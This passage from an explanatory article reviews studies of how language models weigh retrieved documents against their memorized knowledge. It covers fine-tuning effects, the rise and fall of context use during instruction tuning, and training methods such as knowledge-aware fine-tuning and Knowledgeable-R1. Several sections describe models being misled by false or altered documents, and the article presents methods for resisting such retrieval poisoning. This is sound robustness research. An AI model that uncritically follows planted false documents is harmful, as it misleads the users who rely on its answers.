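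Weaker storage is only one possible reason for the decline. Each training step covered about a million tokens, or 2,048 sequences of the shortest length but only 32 of the longest, so the long-sequence models learned from far fewer separate passages at each step. The test items were also short, averaging 28 to 504 tokens, and the best training length was roughly 15 to 32 times the average item. Some of the decline may therefore come from the mismatch between long training texts and short tests.

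Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove that a longer context never increases the minimum information the weights must hold to reach a given error rate. This holds because a model can always ignore the extra text. The proof shows that a model could reach that error rate with less stored knowledge, but not that training will produce such a model.

Their fine-tuning experiment avoids the problem of length. They trained Qwen3 models on questions about health, economics, law and psychology, with eight short documents before each question. In one condition all eight documents supported the correct answer, and in another all eight were irrelevant ones from a different subject. The table compares accuracy on new questions after training in these two conditions.

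| Model | No document at test (%) | Supporting documents (%) | Misleading documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.6 → 23.2 | 47.7 → 73.8 | 25.6 → 8.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.6 → 37.0 | 68.5 → 79.6 | 32.2 → 17.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.4 → 49.1 | 81.2 → 87.8 | 39.0 → 22.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.6 → 55.9 | 84.1 → 89.7 | 41.5 → 23.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.7 → 58.4 | 86.3 → 89.8 | 43.0 → 28.5 |

Training with supporting documents made every model better at using good documents and easier to mislead with bad ones. The effect on stored knowledge was smaller. Accuracy without documents fell by 5.1 points in the largest model and by less than 3 points in the others, compared with the same models before any fine-tuning. A simpler explanation for the weaker resistance to misleading text is that the relevant documents in training had always been right, so the models learned to rely on them. This explanation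 also fits the clean biographies.

To find out which parts of the network were responsible, the researchers repeated the training with supporting documents on the three smallest models, updating only the attention layers or only the feed-forward layers. The attention-only versions scored 2.2 to 9.0 points higher with supporting documents and 5.9 to 12.0 points lower with misleading ones. Without documents they scored 1.9 to 2.9 points lower, but this difference was statistically significant only in the 4-billion-parameter model. The results are therefore good evidence that changes to attention increase reliance on the context, but weaker evidence that feed-forward updates preserve knowledge.

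The researchers also trained tiny models on artificial tasks, varying the number of worked examples in the prompt. More examples increased dependence on the prompt when the task was to transform strings of bits or letters, but made little difference when it was to add or shift digits. The researchers propose that models come to depend on context when it offers an easier solution than learning the rule. They measured ease indirectly, by the average size of the weight updates computed from the error.

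### A rise and fall during instruction tuning

Post-training can change the balance again, and the direction of the change may depend on when training stops. Goyal and colleagues tracked three older models while training them to follow instructions. Averaged across their conflict tests, Llama2-7B's context-following rate rose from about 30 to 60 percent and then fell to about 35 percent, while its scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B showed the same rise and fall, a pattern the researchers call context-parametric inversion.

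The decline began well before the models had seen all the training examples once, so repeated exposure to the same examples doesn't explain it. Learning new facts doesn't explain it either, because the model still became less willing to accept false capitals when the researchers removed every example that mentioned a country or capital. The same happened when they kept only examples that came with a context.

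They attribute the decline to examples whose context repeats something the model already knows. When an instruction asks which country Lionel Messi plays for and includes an overview of his career, for example, the model can answer from either the overview or its own knowledge. To test this explanation, they removed the quarter of the examples that the model could predict best without the context, and the decline almost disappeared.

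They explain the timing by the gradient, the direction in which training changes the weights. For one predicted token, the push on the correct answer's score is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model already gives that answer. Suppose P starts at 0.1 on an example that needs its context and 0.6 on one that doesn't. The pushes are 0.9 and 0.4, so the first example dominates and the model learns to attend to the context. Later, P might be 0.98 and 0.90, making the pushes 0.02 and 0.10, so the second example dominates. If the model can improve its prediction on the second example by attending to "Messi" instead of the career overview, it goes back to relying more on memory.

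Goyal and colleagues prove that this reversal occurs in a one-layer transformer, but the proof covers only the first steps of training and assumes that memory predicts the answers to the redundant examples better than the context does. In the clean biographies, the second mention of a fact was also redundant once the model had memorized it, yet the model kept following the context. Copying always gave the right answer there, so switching to memory would not have improved the model's predictions. Redundant context therefore seems to weaken reliance on context only when memory predicts the answer better.

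The effect of post-training varies across the 2026 studies. Kim and colleagues compared Pythia-6.9B before and after instruction tuning on Tulu, a collection that Goyal and colleagues had also used. The share of conflicts in which the model gave the context's answer rose from 5.3 to 77.7 percent. In Olmo-7B, it rose from 38.9 to 71.6 percent. Fouilhé and colleagues found opposite effects in Qwen3 and Ministral-3 Instruct.

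Comparing only the first and last versions of a model would miss a peak in between, so a large overall increase could still include a late decline. The rise and fall could also explain why model families differ, since their developers may have stopped training at different points or used different shares of examples that needed their context. Testing this would require checkpoints saved during the newer models' post-training.

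### Teaching a model to use relevant documents

Developers can also change the balance through their choice of training examples. In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) wanted models to follow a relevant document even when it contradicted the models' own knowledge, but to ignore an irrelevant one. They counted a document as relevant only if it logically implied an answer to the question. Neeman and colleagues independently developed a similar approach that year.

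The method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning, chooses the target answer based on the document. If the document is relevant, the target is the answer it supports, even if the researchers have replaced the original answer with a false one. If the document is irrelevant or missing, the target is whatever the model answered in a closed-book test, right or wrong. The correct answer would be a worse target in these cases because it would teach the model to answer without using its document, as T5 had learned to do from passages that lacked the answer.

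The model also learns to state where its answer came from. After reading an altered article that places the members of Pink Floyd in the Rolling Stones, it answered "The Rolling Stones (from context)", while the ordinary fine-tuned model still answered "Pink Floyd". This label could help a user notice that the answer depends on the document. But the method checks only relevance, so a false document that clearly answers the question gets priority over a correct memory.

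Li and colleagues report that the method improved both abilities in T5 and in Google's PaLM models. The benefits of adding false documents may not extend far beyond similar tasks. When Goyal and colleagues added passages with swapped names to an instruction-tuning set, at 10 percent of its size, their model improved at following altered biographies but not at ending famous quotations with an unexpected word. Its accuracy on SQuAD, where the passages are true, fell from 76 to 62 percent. Adding such passages to a larger set, at only 1 percent of its size, left SQuAD accuracy about the same but did little to stop the decline in context use.

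Kim and colleagues shifted the balance in both directions by giving their biography models a short second round of training on text about 1,000 people. A model that had learned to resist its context followed it more often after training on error-free text. Training on text with errors made a model that had always followed its context rely more on memory, mainly when it was confident. They suggest including more errors in the training text for a product that searches the open web, and fewer for one that reads a curated legal or medical database. So far, they have shown these effects only in their small artificial setting.

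### Rewarding correct answers against false documents

With reinforcement learning, a developer doesn't have to decide in advance whether the model should rely on the prompt or its memory. Training makes the model's better answers more likely. GRPO, a common version, does this by generating several answers to the same prompt and rewarding those that score above the group's average. But if the prompt contains a persuasive false document, the model may rarely produce the answer from memory, so training has little or no chance to reinforce it.

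*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) addresses this problem with a method called Knowledgeable-R1. For each question, the model writes some answers with the retrieved document and others without it. The method then pools both sets and treats the answers written without the document as possible answers to the prompt that contains it.

Suppose the document is false, and the model gets one of four answers right with the document and three of four right from memory, without it. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the eight answers have an average reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Each correct answer therefore scores (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1, and each wrong one scores −1. Training raises the probability of the three correct memory answers even when the false document is present. The method also shrinks the penalty for wrong memory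 answers, to as little as a hundredth of its original size, so that the model doesn't stop relying on its memory just because documents are usually better. Answers written with the document get an additional score from a comparison among themselves, which favors the document when both sources are right.

The main experiments used equal numbers of true and false documents. The table compares the method with GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B. The columns for false documents include only questions that the model could originally answer without a document.

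| Questions | False document, answer known: GRPO (%) | False document, answer known: Knowledgeable-R1 (%) | True document, all questions: GRPO (%) | True document, all questions: Knowledgeable-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 62.5 | 66.0 | 80.0 | 80.9 |
| Several steps | 57.6 | 89.6 | 77.6 | 75.1 |
| Several contradictions | 46.5 | 79.6 | 77.4 | 75.5 |

The 22.89-point gain reported in the abstract is the average improvement in the false-document columns. Across all questions with false documents, including those the model couldn't originally answer, the average gain over GRPO was about 13 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gain on known questions was about 10 points. The abstract also claims no loss with accurate documents, but accuracy fell by about 2 points on two of the three question sets in the table, and Llama's accuracy on multi-step questions fell by 4.3 points. The paper reports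 that giving more weight to answers written with the document closes this gap and keeps most of the resistance to false documents.

The method seems to do more than make the model distrust documents. On the questions with several contradictions, it raised accuracy by 33 points when the model's memory was right and the document wrong, and lowered it by only 3 points when the document was right and memory wrong. A general shift toward memory would have lowered accuracy more in the second case.

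Some of the improvement did not come from choosing between sources. On the same questions, when both the original memory answer and the document were wrong, the trained model answered correctly 22.6 percent of the time, compared with 10.4 percent for GRPO. The trained model may have become better at recalling facts, or at writing them in the form that exact-match scoring required.

Training on one set of multi-step questions also helped on another, where Knowledgeable-R1 beat GRPO by about 4 points in both models. On a third set, it roughly matched GRPO in Qwen and scored 2 points lower in Llama. These sets mix useful passages with distracting ones. But the false documents came from the same benchmark in training and testing, so the model may have learned to recognize how that benchmark alters its texts. A better test would use false pages that people wrote to deceive readers, on subjects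 absent from training.
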